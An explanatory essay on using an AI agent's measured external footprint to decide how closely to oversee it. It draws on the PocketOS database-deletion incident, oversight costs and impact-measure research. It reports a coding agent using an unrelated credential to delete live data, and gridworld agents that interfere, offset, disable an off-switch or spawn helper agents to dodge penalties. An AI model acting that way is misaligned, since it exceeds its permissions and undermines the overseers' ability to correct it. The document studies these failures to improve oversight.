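# Measuring an AI agent's external footprint to decide how closely to oversee it

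## What an agent's footprint is and why oversight might follow it

An AI agent is a system, usually a language model with tools, that can take actions such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Its external footprint is the set of changes those actions make outside it, such as a deleted file, a message in a customer's inbox or money moved to a different account. Whoever deploys an agent must decide how closely to check what it does. One approach is to use the footprint to guide that decision, checking an action more closely the more it changes and the harder those changes are to undo.

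On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. The AI Incident Database lists the event as *Incident 1469*, and the fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups.

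The next morning rental firms had drivers at the counter and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway recovered the data that weekend, in about 30 minutes once its chief executive and Crane were in contact, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Railway's own account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the command and adds a telling detail. Through Railway's dashboard, the same deletion would have stayed reversible for 48 hours. The programming interface that the agent used carried it out at once. (Railway has since given the interface the same delay.)

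A rule that sorted work by task would have let this task through, because staging work looks harmless. The call differed from the routine calls around it in its effect, which depended as much on Railway's interface as on the agent.

### The basic terms

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. The *operator* is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and is responsible for it, and the *user* is whoever gives it instructions, often one of the operator's employees. A *third party* is anyone else the agent's actions affect. PocketOS was the operator of its coding agent, and the rental firms and the drivers at their counters were third parties. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes affected people from those who delegate or operate because people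 who never delegated anything can still bear the consequences, so they need their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy.

A *tool call* is one request by the agent to a tool, with its arguments. In the PocketOS case, it was an instruction to delete a volume, plus the volume's identifier. The tool call is the usual unit of measurement because an observer can count and classify calls without knowing how each customer has built its agent. This allowed Anthropic to study a sample of 998,481 calls. But Anthropic had to analyse each call in isolation and could not reconstruct how calls add up over a longer stretch of work. Calls also vary in how much they do, since an agent can email 300 people through one call or through 300.

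An agent's *footprint* is the set of changes its actions make outside its own working state (its notes, its reasoning, and the text it has in view), compared with a stated *baseline*. The baseline is the course of events used for comparison, such as what would happen if the agent did nothing. Without a baseline, the measurement would include changes the agent didn't cause, such as orders arriving and prices moving while it works. Research on impact measures, which penalise an AI system for changing its surroundings, has produced several rival baselines.

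*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on pricing the risk of agents' actions, gives a formal definition close to this one. It splits the state of the environment into an internal part and an external part. The external part contains components that a contract lists in advance: financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties, legal commitments, and security permissions. An action counts if it changes the probabilities of what happens next to at least one of those components, compared with a "no-op" (an action that does nothing), and if the agent cannot reverse the change by itself, freely and at once.

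The footprint is wider than that in one respect, because it includes easily reversible changes, which are later graded as slight. The paper calls actions "side-effect-bearing" whether or not anyone requested the effect. In the narrower sense, a *side effect* is a change neither requested nor authorised in the agent's instructions. The loss of PocketOS's database was both part of the footprint and a side effect in this narrower sense, whereas a refund that a manager ordered is only part of the footprint.

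### Six actions by a shop's agent

In this invented example, an online shop's agent handles orders, customer messages and purchases from suppliers. Its actions include the following six.

| No. | Action |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 40 order records |
| 2 | Edits a shipping note; the system saves the old version |
| 3 | Refunds $120 to one customer |
| 4 | Emails 300 customers a $10 discount code |
| 5 | Cancels an $8,000 supplier order, which the supplier will reinstate for a 5% fee |
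| 6 | Deletes 2,000 customer records that have no backup |

The shop is the operator, an employee who instructs the agent is the user, and the customers and the supplier are third parties. The cancellation involves the most money and the deletion involves the most records, so even this short list has no obvious order of importance.

### What the footprint is not

Capability is what an agent could do. It depends on the model's skill and the access its operator has given it, which people often conflate. Zhu and Cai point out that a model can reason well but have no authority to act, while a weak model can hold broad credentials. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and had no idea, Crane writes, that it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab concedes that the token carried more access than the work required. Such access limits how large an agent's footprint can be, but only the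 agent's actions show how large it actually is on a given day.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts independently of user involvement, and capability as its performance on benchmarks. The two can vary separately. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sketches how a developer could run the same agent, with the same model, tools, environment and request, at any of five levels of autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) uses separate scales for capability and autonomy, and lets an agent's capability inform but not determine how much autonomy it may have. An agent's footprint is also independent of its autonomy. The supplier loses the $8,000 order whether the shop's agent chose to cancel it or a manager told it to.

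Risk is the concept closest to an agent's footprint and the easiest to confuse with it. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a controller that decides how much scrutiny each tool call gets. It defines the expected harm of an action as *p* × *c*, where the failure probability *p* is the chance that the action is wrong for the task, the policy or the state of the world, and the consequence *c* is the harm done if it is wrong, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its example compares a read-only search with an irreversible transfer, each with a 20% chance of error. If *c* were, say, 0.05 for the search and 0.9 for the transfer, the expected harms would be 0.01 and 0.18, an eighteenfold difference that a check based only on the agent's uncertainty would not detect.

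The footprint helps to estimate *c*. Zhang and colleagues, for example, scale their consequence score by the number of records, the amount and the cost of rolling the action back, which are all footprint quantities. But the footprint contains no information about *p*, since a $120 refund moves the same money whether or not the shop owes it.

An action can also be risky while leaving hardly any footprint in the ordinary sense. When Anthropic had its model Claude rate groups of similar tool calls from 1 to 10, automated monitoring of system health scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records for people who asked for them scored 3.2 and 4.4. Looking up a medical record does not change it, so any harm comes from who sees it. These are a model's estimates from partial information, so the decimals deserve little weight, but autonomy and risk ratings clearly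 do not rise and fall together.

### Oversight levels and what they cost

The *oversight level* is how much checking an action receives. There are three main levels, in rising order of cost to the people involved.

At the lowest level of oversight, someone reads a sample of the agent's log after it has acted. This doesn't delay the agent, and the operator can control how much staff time it takes by choosing the sample size. The drawback is that any change the agent made has already happened by the time of the review. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) considers retrospective review insufficient on its own for irreversible actions that would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

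The next form of oversight is an automated check before the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for the check in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Tools that cannot modify anything skip the check, and so do edits to files inside the project, which a developer can review and revert. Everything else goes to a classifier, a second model that first gives a quick yes or no and reasons at length only about what the quick pass has flagged. The check uses a little computing and raises some false alarms. On 10,000 real tool calls, the quick pass wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the reasoning stage reduced that to 0.4%. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, as the agent looks for another way to do the job. The check needs no human attention unless blocks accumulate.

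Requiring human approval before an agent acts is the highest level of oversight, and it is burdensome in several ways. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that put questions to a person with limited attention. It applies separate penalties for each period a task remains unfinished, for the interruption when a notification arrives, and for the time the person spends answering. The interruption penalty applies even if the agent withdraws the question before anyone reads it. The model covers requests for clarification, but requests for approval impose the same burdens. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adds a further penalty for requests that demand much of the user or have little justification. In their simulations, Zhang and colleagues set the interaction cost of human approval at 0.65, compared with at most 0.04 for the automated options. They assumed these figures rather than measuring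 them, though most people who have handled many approval prompts would agree that human approval is more burdensome.

An operator may of course also forbid an action outright. That is a limit on the agent's permissions, however, and involves no checking.

### Why not check everything equally

Suppose the shop's agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each one. Approving them all would take eight hours and twenty minutes, which is a full-time job, and the agent would spend most of its day waiting. Zhu and Cai observe that confirming every action can remove the value of delegating. In practice, human involvement seems to fall as tasks become more complex. In Anthropic's data, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, against 67% on highly complex ones. The company's first explanation is that step-by-step approval becomes less practical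 as the number of steps grows. People also pay less attention when they have to approve so many actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts, and that users approve 97% of the prompts.

Checking every action equally lightly is feasible, but it doesn't reliably catch harmful actions in time. A reviewer who read a random 1% of calls would have had a one in a hundred chance of seeing the PocketOS deletion, and would have seen it too late to prevent it.

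The case for uneven checking depends on serious actions being rare, as they appear to be. Anthropic classed only 0.8% of the calls in its sample as apparently irreversible. At that rate, the shop would have eight such calls in its thousand, and a person could judge them in four minutes. Cursor's developers also report that only a small share of agent actions need their classifier's review. The 0.8% figure may not hold for the shop, though, because nearly half of Anthropic's sample was software engineering, where version control makes many changes easy to revert. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, so an agent that writes to customers all day would have a far higher share.

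The evidence that agents grow more careful as the stakes rise is poor. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent configurations on 2,208 variants of routine software-operations requests, many of them deliberately vague about the action, the target or the scope. In 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed something it should have left alone or did more than the task required. Those rates come from deliberately unclear instructions, so they overstate what an operator who gives precise instructions would see. More worryingly, the agents were barely less willing to act when the wording placed the same operation on a shared or production system, where a mistake would spread and nobody could undo it.

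### Can a measured footprint set the level of checking?

Published guidance already considers qualities similar to footprint. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends approval for every irreversible action, including file deletions, emails and purchases, and closer scrutiny of anything that reaches external systems or other people. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades an action by whether the environment offers a way to restore the earlier state, whether the effect reaches another party, and whether the action gives someone standing access. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts actions into twelve classes, from reading data to creating further agents. Sorting actions by kind is quick but coarse. The financial scheme rates notifying a customer as "hard to reverse" and puts an email to one customer in the same class as an email to 300.

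The distinction between footprint and risk suggests that a measured footprint alone cannot determine how much checking an action deserves. The operator also needs an estimate of *p* and has to know whether the instructions authorised the change, what the check would cost, and whether it would catch the error, since someone who approves a change without reading it won't catch anything. Zhang and colleagues combine most of these in one rule, which is to choose the check that minimises the sum of the remaining expected harm and the cost of checking.

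Approval has to come before the action, when the footprint is still a forecast, and forecasts can be badly wrong. When asked afterwards to explain the deletion, the PocketOS agent generated an explanation that it had guessed only staging would be affected. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the forecast described there would have given the deletion a small footprint and led to a light check. Operators who rely on an agent's own predictions are exposed to this kind of error, so they have reason to record what past actions changed and use those records to correct the forecasts.

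## Choosing the baseline against which effects are measured

A footprint is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. To score what the shop's agent did in a morning, the operator must estimate what the shop's systems would have contained at noon without it, and the operator can reasonably make that estimate in more than one way.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, break the problem into three parts: a default world to compare with, a measure of the difference between that world and the actual one, and a model that predicts both. Most of the research they review comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Researchers there wanted to discourage side effects without listing them all in advance. A robot that has to carry a box across a room should not break a vase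 on the way, even if nobody thought to mention the vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave their agents a total reward of

task reward − β × d(s, s′)

where s is the state of the world after the agent's action, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart the two are, and β is a weight that the designer sets. The baseline and the distance measure are separate choices, and each can go wrong in its own way.

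The mistakes that caused bad behaviour in these experiments would also give wrong scores to an operator who measures a deployed agent's footprint without training the agent with a penalty. If the agent learns that a smaller footprint brings lighter checks, the same mistakes could cause bad behaviour again.

### Three baselines and how each goes wrong

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. It requires only a snapshot and no prediction, but every change anyone else makes also counts towards the agent's score.

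Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the consequence in a gridworld, a tiny simulated world in which an agent moves one square at a time. A sushi dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which it can do without touching the dish. But a customer eating the sushi is an irreversible change from the starting state, so the penalty gave the agent a reason to prevent it. With either of the distance measures explained below, the agent took the dish off the belt, which the researchers call *interference*. An agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone.

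The *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. But this baseline can cause problems when the agent's job is to prevent something. In a second gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stays intact. In five of the eight versions of the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which is called *offsetting*. An agent with no penalty again behaved almost perfectly, so a penalty with the wrong baseline can be worse than none.

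*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The actual world and the baseline both include the agent's earlier actions, so each action counts once, when it happens, and the agent has no reason to undo a rescue. When the researchers tried the other two baselines in their method, both failures reappeared. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person, and with the inaction baseline, it put a rescued vase back on the belt.

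A baseline that skips only the agent's latest action can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase later breaks. Right after the action the vase is still whole, so the actual world barely differs from the one in which the agent skipped that step. By the time the vase breaks, both worlds include the earlier action, so the breakage never affects the score. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, which simulates both worlds forward with the agent idle and compares the futures. The vase breaks in only one of them, so the agent incurs the penalty when it puts the vase down.

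Even with rollouts, an agent may have no incentive to prevent harm it has set in motion, as *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows. In its example, an agent has to open the front door to go to a store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout penalises the agent for the vase as soon as it opens the door. After that, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door behind it. Under the inaction baseline, it does gain by closing the door, because the vase would be intact if the agent had stayed at home.

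Closing the door is also offsetting, since the agent undoes something it did, but here offsetting is desirable. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the store, whereas saving the vase was the purpose of taking it off the belt. They recommend the inaction baseline, combined with a task reward that continues for as long as the result of the work lasts, so that the agent does not undo it.

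In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) raised three objections to rewarding the agent for keeping its task finished. A reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work might also be large enough to make it ignore the work's side effects. Many tasks have no distinct finished state to reward. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished also has a reason to avoid being switched off. They concluded that offsetting was still an unsolved problem.

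Naiff and Goel suggest applying the inaction baseline over a limited window, a compromise that suits deployed agents better than either extreme. Undoing a change within the window is mostly cleanup, but reversing an old change can do serious harm because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. If the shop's agent notices within a minute that it has edited the wrong shipping note, it should restore the note. If it withdraws a discount three weeks after customers heard about it, the withdrawal is a new effect on those customers and belongs in the footprint.

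### Relative reachability

An obvious measure of distance is how hard it is to return to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues tested this measure in a gridworld where a box stands between the agent and its goal. Pushing the box down wedges it permanently in a corner, while pushing it right leaves it movable but puts the agent on the other side, unable to restore the exact starting position. Because neither push is fully reversible, both received the maximum penalty, so the agent took the shorter route and wedged the box. This happened under all three baselines. A footprint score that only recorded whether an action was reversible would have the same flaw, because it would rate one unrecallable email the same as the deletion of 2,000 customer records.

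*Relative reachability* grades the loss by counting how many states have become harder to reach:

d(s, s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

N is the number of possible states of the world, and the sum runs over every state x. R(s, x) is the reachability of x from the current state s, on a scale from 0 to 1, and R(s′, x) is its reachability from the baseline state. The "max" keeps losses in reachability relative to the baseline and sets gains to zero. Reachability is the expected value of γⁿ when the agent takes the best route, where n is the number of steps to x and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 1, reachability is the probability of ever reaching x.

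Suppose a miniature shop has one customer record, which either exists or does not, and one shipping note, which has either its old or its new wording, giving four possible states. In the baseline, the record exists and all four states are reachable, so each has a reachability of 1. If the agent deletes the record and there is no backup, the two states that include the record drop to 0. The other two stay at 1 because the note can still take either wording. The measure is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5.

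With a discount factor below 1, reversible changes also receive a small penalty. Suppose γ is 0.99 and an action leaves all four states reachable but puts one ten steps away instead of five. That state's reachability falls from 0.951 to 0.904, and the measure comes to about 0.012.

### Attainable utility preservation

The method that Turner and colleagues proposed, *attainable utility preservation*, replaces states with goals. They reasoned that a damaging action usually gets in the way of many goals at once. Paint on a factory floor is a setback for every goal that involves a clean floor, and probably for whatever the designer really wanted as well. So the designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it doesn't pursue, and penalises it for changing how well it could pursue them:

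penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The sum runs over the auxiliary goals, numbered by i. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent would expect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards discounted. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, so the formula uses the stepwise baseline, comparing each action with doing nothing in the current state. The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts.

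Because the units of reward are arbitrary, the method divides the penalty by a scale, which is the total value of all the auxiliary goals if the agent does nothing:

scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The agent then receives its task reward minus λ × penalty / scale, where λ sets how cautious it should be.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, worth 10 and 4 if the agent does nothing and 6 and 4 if it acts. The penalty is |6 − 10| + |4 − 4| = 4. Dividing it by the scale, 10 + 4 = 14, gives 0.286. Multiplying that by the default λ of 0.67 gives a deduction of 0.19, so an action that earned a task reward of 1 would be worth 0.81.

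If the first goal had risen from 10 to 14, the penalty would also have been 4. Counting gains is useful, even though nobody minds an agent becoming more able to do useful things, because harmful actions can also raise these values. For example, an agent that is about to be switched off will achieve nothing for any goal if it does nothing. Disabling the switch therefore raises every value, and a measure that counts only losses gives that action a penalty of zero. When Turner and colleagues tested this case, agents using relative reachability disabled the switch, as did agents using a version of the new method that ignored gains. Agents using the full method left the switch alone, provided they had a model with which to look ahead. Similarly, a measure that counts only losses would give no penalty to an agent that gives itself new permissions, because doing so destroys nothing.

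Turner and colleagues found that randomly generated auxiliary goals worked, and that five were enough in one of the gridworlds. The two methods are closely related. Attainable utility becomes relative reachability when it uses one auxiliary goal for each possible state and counts only losses.

### From low-impact AI to SafeLife

This line of research began with a concern about much more powerful systems. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) wanted a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips to make a few more of them and otherwise leave the world alone. Its utility function would be U = u − μR, where u rewards the goal, R is a penalty for impact and μ is a weight. Their baseline was the world in which the AI had never been turned on. They imagined the activating signal passing through a wire with a tiny chance of failure, so that this world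 would have a definite probability.

They proposed comparing the two worlds on millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They hoped that no AI could take over the world without disturbing some of these. In their main version, R is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. Using probabilities also excludes chance effects. If an AI makes breakfast for a fickle voter and the choice of fruit happens to swing a close election, the AI has not had a high impact in their sense, because nobody could have predicted the result from the breakfast.

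Armstrong and Levinstein ran no experiments, and they acknowledged difficulties. One could start with μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI becomes useful. But even after a million uneventful reductions, the next might skip the useful range and make the AI dangerous. They also noted that several low-impact AIs could have a large impact together.

The gridworld studies made the idea computable by shrinking the world to a few dozen states. The future-tasks method, from the paper with the door example, gave it a firmer theoretical basis. The agent earns extra reward for how well it could complete a randomly chosen later task in the world it leaves behind. If it breaks the vase, it loses the reward for every later task that involves the vase. But this reward also gives the agent a reason to interfere again, since some later task might involve the sushi. Krakovna and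 colleagues therefore added an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing so far. The real agent gets credit for a later task only once both agents could have completed it. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the credit is γ raised to the larger number. A task that would have become impossible anyway earns nothing, so the agent has no reason to protect it. In a world without chance events, this method produces the same incentives as relative reachability.

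In the sushi restaurant, the agent interfered in every episode without the reference and in none with it. The researchers also tested a plain reward for reversibility, which protected a vase in the agent's path but failed wherever the task itself required something irreversible. In puzzles with two and three boxes, it left as many boxes stuck as using no safeguard. The future-tasks method left none stuck in the two-box puzzle. But even in the three-box puzzle, which is small enough for a person to take in at a glance, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and a neural-network approximation left about one box stuck per episode. The paper also took the baseline as given and left how to choose one to later work.

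Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a much harder test in *SafeLife 1.0*. SafeLife is a grid on which cells live and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life, so patterns grow, oscillate and collapse even if the agent does nothing. The agent earns reward by building some patterns and removing others, but fragile green patterns that earn it no reward lie in the way. The side-effect score compares the green cells after the agent's run with the green cells as they would have been if it had never acted. Some levels contain spawners, which create new cells at random, so using a single run without the agent as the baseline would be arbitrary. Wainwright and Eckersley instead sampled 1,000 successive states from each case, with and without the agent's actions, and calculated how much rearranging it would take to turn one distribution into the other.

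Agents that learned only from the task reward became competent but did a lot of damage. Their side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, as they began to act less aimlessly, then stayed level even as they became more efficient. The researchers also tried penalizing changes from the starting state. When the penalty was high, the agents tended towards doing nothing. In levels with spawners, they preferred destroying a spawner to letting it produce new cells, which is the sushi problem in a far more complicated environment.

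Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They used a single auxiliary goal, which they generated automatically by training a network to compress each view of the game into one number and using that number as the reward. The table compares the resulting agents with agents that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

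| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% of the unpenalised agent's |

The comparison with a starting-state penalty is more useful for choosing a baseline. This cruder penalty prevented more side effects than attainable utility preservation on the pattern-removal task and on the building task with many green cells, though it also reduced reward more. Only the agent caused changes in those levels, so the starting state was an accurate baseline. In levels with spawners, which change the surroundings without the agent, agents with the starting-state penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. Deployed agents work in surroundings that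 keep changing, so the levels with spawners are the closer comparison.

Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same levels used for training, and side effects tended to increase as the levels became more varied. At high values of λ, the agents stopped moving. The agents were small networks learning a game in 2020, so the percentages don't predict how a language-model agent would behave. The experiments are still the best evidence that interference and offsetting happen when the baseline is wrong.

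### What blocks direct use on deployed agents

Relative reachability requires a list of every possible state. The shop has at least 2,000 customer records. Even if each record can only be present or absent, that gives at least 2²⁰⁰⁰ states, a number with 603 digits. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that their exact measure was impractical beyond gridworlds and suggested using a set of representative states, but somebody would have to choose them.

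Attainable utility preservation avoids the list but needs value functions (the Qᵢ in the formula), which a language-model agent does not come with. In SafeLife, learning the values for one auxiliary goal took a million steps of practice, and the shop cannot let its agent delete customer records repeatedly so that the agent can learn what it loses. The gridworld experiments also used a perfect model of the environment to predict what would happen without the agent, and no such model exists for how 300 people will respond to a discount.

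A deeper problem is that both formulas measure what the agent could still do, whereas a footprint is largely the agent's effects on other people. Emailing 300 customers hardly affects the agent's later options, so it might incur almost no penalty. Naiff and Goel describe a related loophole, in which an agent avoids a penalty on its own growing power by creating a second agent whose powers the measure ignores. The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether it is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It would choose a process that emits a little poison over one that emits a lot of harmless oxygen.

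The formulas also assume that "doing nothing" is a definite and neutral option. Krakovna and colleagues point out that for an agent driving along a winding road, doing nothing means a crash. Measured against a crash, spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a side effect. Wainwright and Eckersley conclude from the same situation that the agent might judge it least disruptive to take its hands off the wheel. Office work has slower versions of this problem, such as a payment falling due, a complaint passing its response date, or an order becoming binding at five o'clock unless somebody cancels it.

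Researchers disagree about what a baseline should represent. Lindner and colleagues say it should represent a safe policy, one that harms neither the environment nor the system itself. In the future-tasks paper, Krakovna and colleagues say it should represent whatever happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent did not cause it. The default baseline is better for determining what the agent caused, but the safe-policy baseline is more useful to someone deciding whether an action should go ahead, since that person needs to know what the agent could safely do instead. The two baselines usually coincide when no deadline is near, but they can give very different footprints for the same action when one is.

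### A named default and a difference from it

Operators of deployed agents can use a simpler version of these formulas. They choose a default action in advance and record how the actual outcome differs from the one the default would have produced.

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the fullest version for tool-using agents and uses it to price actions. Each action has a "safe default", the available action that keeps the same intent but commits the least to the outside world. The default for sending an email is saving a draft. For paying an invoice, it is drafting the payment for approval, and for dropping a database table, it is logging the proposed change without carrying it out. The contract fixes each action's default beforehand, so the operator cannot pick whichever default makes the action seem cheapest after seeing the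 price.

Other recent work compares actions with a specified alternative. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, reuse the attainable-utility penalty but replace Q-values with overseers' scores and use a baseline action such as deferring. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises harm relative to a reference action. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy in which the reference is an agent that always delegates to a human, though the proposal uses this reference to judge performance rather than to measure impact.

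A named default avoids most of the obstacles. The operator needs to list only the things to watch, such as messages, balances, orders and records, rather than all states. The operator can then count differences in those things directly, without value functions. The default is also easier to predict than a world without the agent, because a default such as leaving a draft in a folder changes very little.

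When the operator compares sending an email with leaving it as a draft, they have to decide what would have happened to the draft. It is better to assume that it stays unsent. If the operator instead assumes that a manager would have approved it within the hour, the email would have gone out anyway, and the difference between sending and drafting would be almost nothing. The agent's measured footprint would then shrink as people approved drafts more readily, and checking would be lightest where approval is most automatic.

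**Action 4** emails 300 customers a $10 discount code. The default is to save the email as a draft that nobody sends. Compared with that default, the action puts 300 messages in customers' inboxes and commits the shop to as much as $3,000 in discounts, if each customer can use the code once. Orders that arrive in the meantime for unrelated reasons would also arrive under the default, so they don't count as effects of the action. A starting-state baseline would attribute them all to the agent.

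The email's effects are delayed. A second after it goes out, no customer has used the code and no money has moved, so the shop should record the commitment at once and follow the actual cost until the code expires. Even then, a count of used codes will not show exactly what difference the email made. Some customers would have bought anyway, costing the shop $10 each, while others bring in sales that would not have happened without the email. The shop could estimate the split by holding the code back from a random group of customers. The 300 messages and the $3,000 ceiling are probably enough for deciding on oversight, and both are known before the agent sends anything.

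**Action 5** cancels the $8,000 supplier order. The default is to draft the cancellation and let the order stand. Compared with that default, the supplier loses an $8,000 order and the shop loses its claim to the goods. The supplier would reinstate the order for a 5% fee, or $400. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes for grading how reversible an action like this is.

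Suppose a manager asked for the cancellation, and the agent cancelled the order at two o'clock and reinstated it at four, paying the fee. The measured effect depends heavily on the baseline.

| Baseline | What the agent's record shows at the end of the day |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The $400 fee, plus everything anyone else changed that day |
| Agent never acted | The $400 fee |
| Agent skipped only this step | An $8,000 cancellation, then an $8,000 reinstatement with a $400 fee |

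If the shop judged its agent by the net change over the day, reinstating the order would shrink the measured footprint from $8,000 to $400, even though the agent had undone what the manager wanted and charged the shop for it, much like the agent that put the vase back on the belt. If nobody had asked for the cancellation, reinstating the order would be a sensible repair, like closing the door. Because the numbers are identical in both cases, the shop can tell them apart only if it keeps both entries, each measured against its own default, and notes which change somebody had requested.

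A deadline can make the default risky. Suppose the supplier starts production at 5:00 p.m. and accepts no cancellations after that. At 9:00 a.m., a drafted cancellation leaves both options open. At 4:55 p.m., it will commit the shop to paying $8,000 unless somebody approves it within five minutes. The difference between cancelling and drafting is still $8,000, but drafting is no longer the cautious choice. The shop should write down when each default expires and what happens then. For late cancellations, it could name a different default, such as asking the supplier for one more day.

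## Recording what the agent did and what changed

Besides a named default to compare with, the shop needs a reliable account of what its agent did and what was there before. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents have an advantage over human employees because developers can design them to produce detailed records automatically. But a record that helps a developer find out why a run failed can still be useless for working out whom the run affected and by how much.

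### What a log entry needs

To compare the outcome of a tool call with the default, the operator needs a record of the state before the call, the tool's name, its full arguments and the result. The operator can't tell from an entry that reads only "sent email" whether the agent sent one message or 300.

When an agent sends a message, the log should contain the actual addresses at the moment of sending, or at least their number, because the call's arguments often refer to recipients indirectly. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends a slide deck to the group its user named. The call looks like routine internal email, but the group's membership list includes an outside address. The shop's agent might likewise send its discount code to "customers with no order in 90 days", a list that will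 have different members next week.

Other entries help the operator interpret the footprint without changing its size. With the name of the person who delegated the task and the wording of the instruction, the operator can tell requested changes from side effects. If someone approved the action, the log should include what they saw when approving it. Links to the session and to any parent agent let the operator add up calls that belong together. Without them, a mailing of 300 that an agent splits among three sub-agents would look like three separate mailings of 100.

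The prior state is the most awkward part to record. For action 2, the shipping note, the shop's system already saves the old version, so the log can point to it. For action 6, the deletion of 2,000 customer records, a complete copy would serve as a backup and make the deletion reversible. That is a good reason to make the copy, unless the customers had asked the shop to erase their data, in which case keeping a copy would defeat the purpose. Without a copy, a count and a list of record numbers would still show which records were deleted.

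An entry for action 4, with invented details, might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action, session and parent agent | Action 4; morning session; no parent agent |
| Agent | Shop agent, with its version and the model it runs on |
| Delegated by | A marketing employee, with the full text of the instruction |
| Tool and arguments | Bulk email tool; subject, body, discount code, customer list |
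| Prior state | Draft unsent; discount code inactive |
| Default | Leave the draft unsent |
| Recipients | The 300 addresses on the list at 10:02 a.m. |
| Amounts | $10 per customer, one use each; at most $3,000; code expires after 30 days |
| Approval | None |
| Result | Email service accepted 300 messages at 10:02 a.m. |

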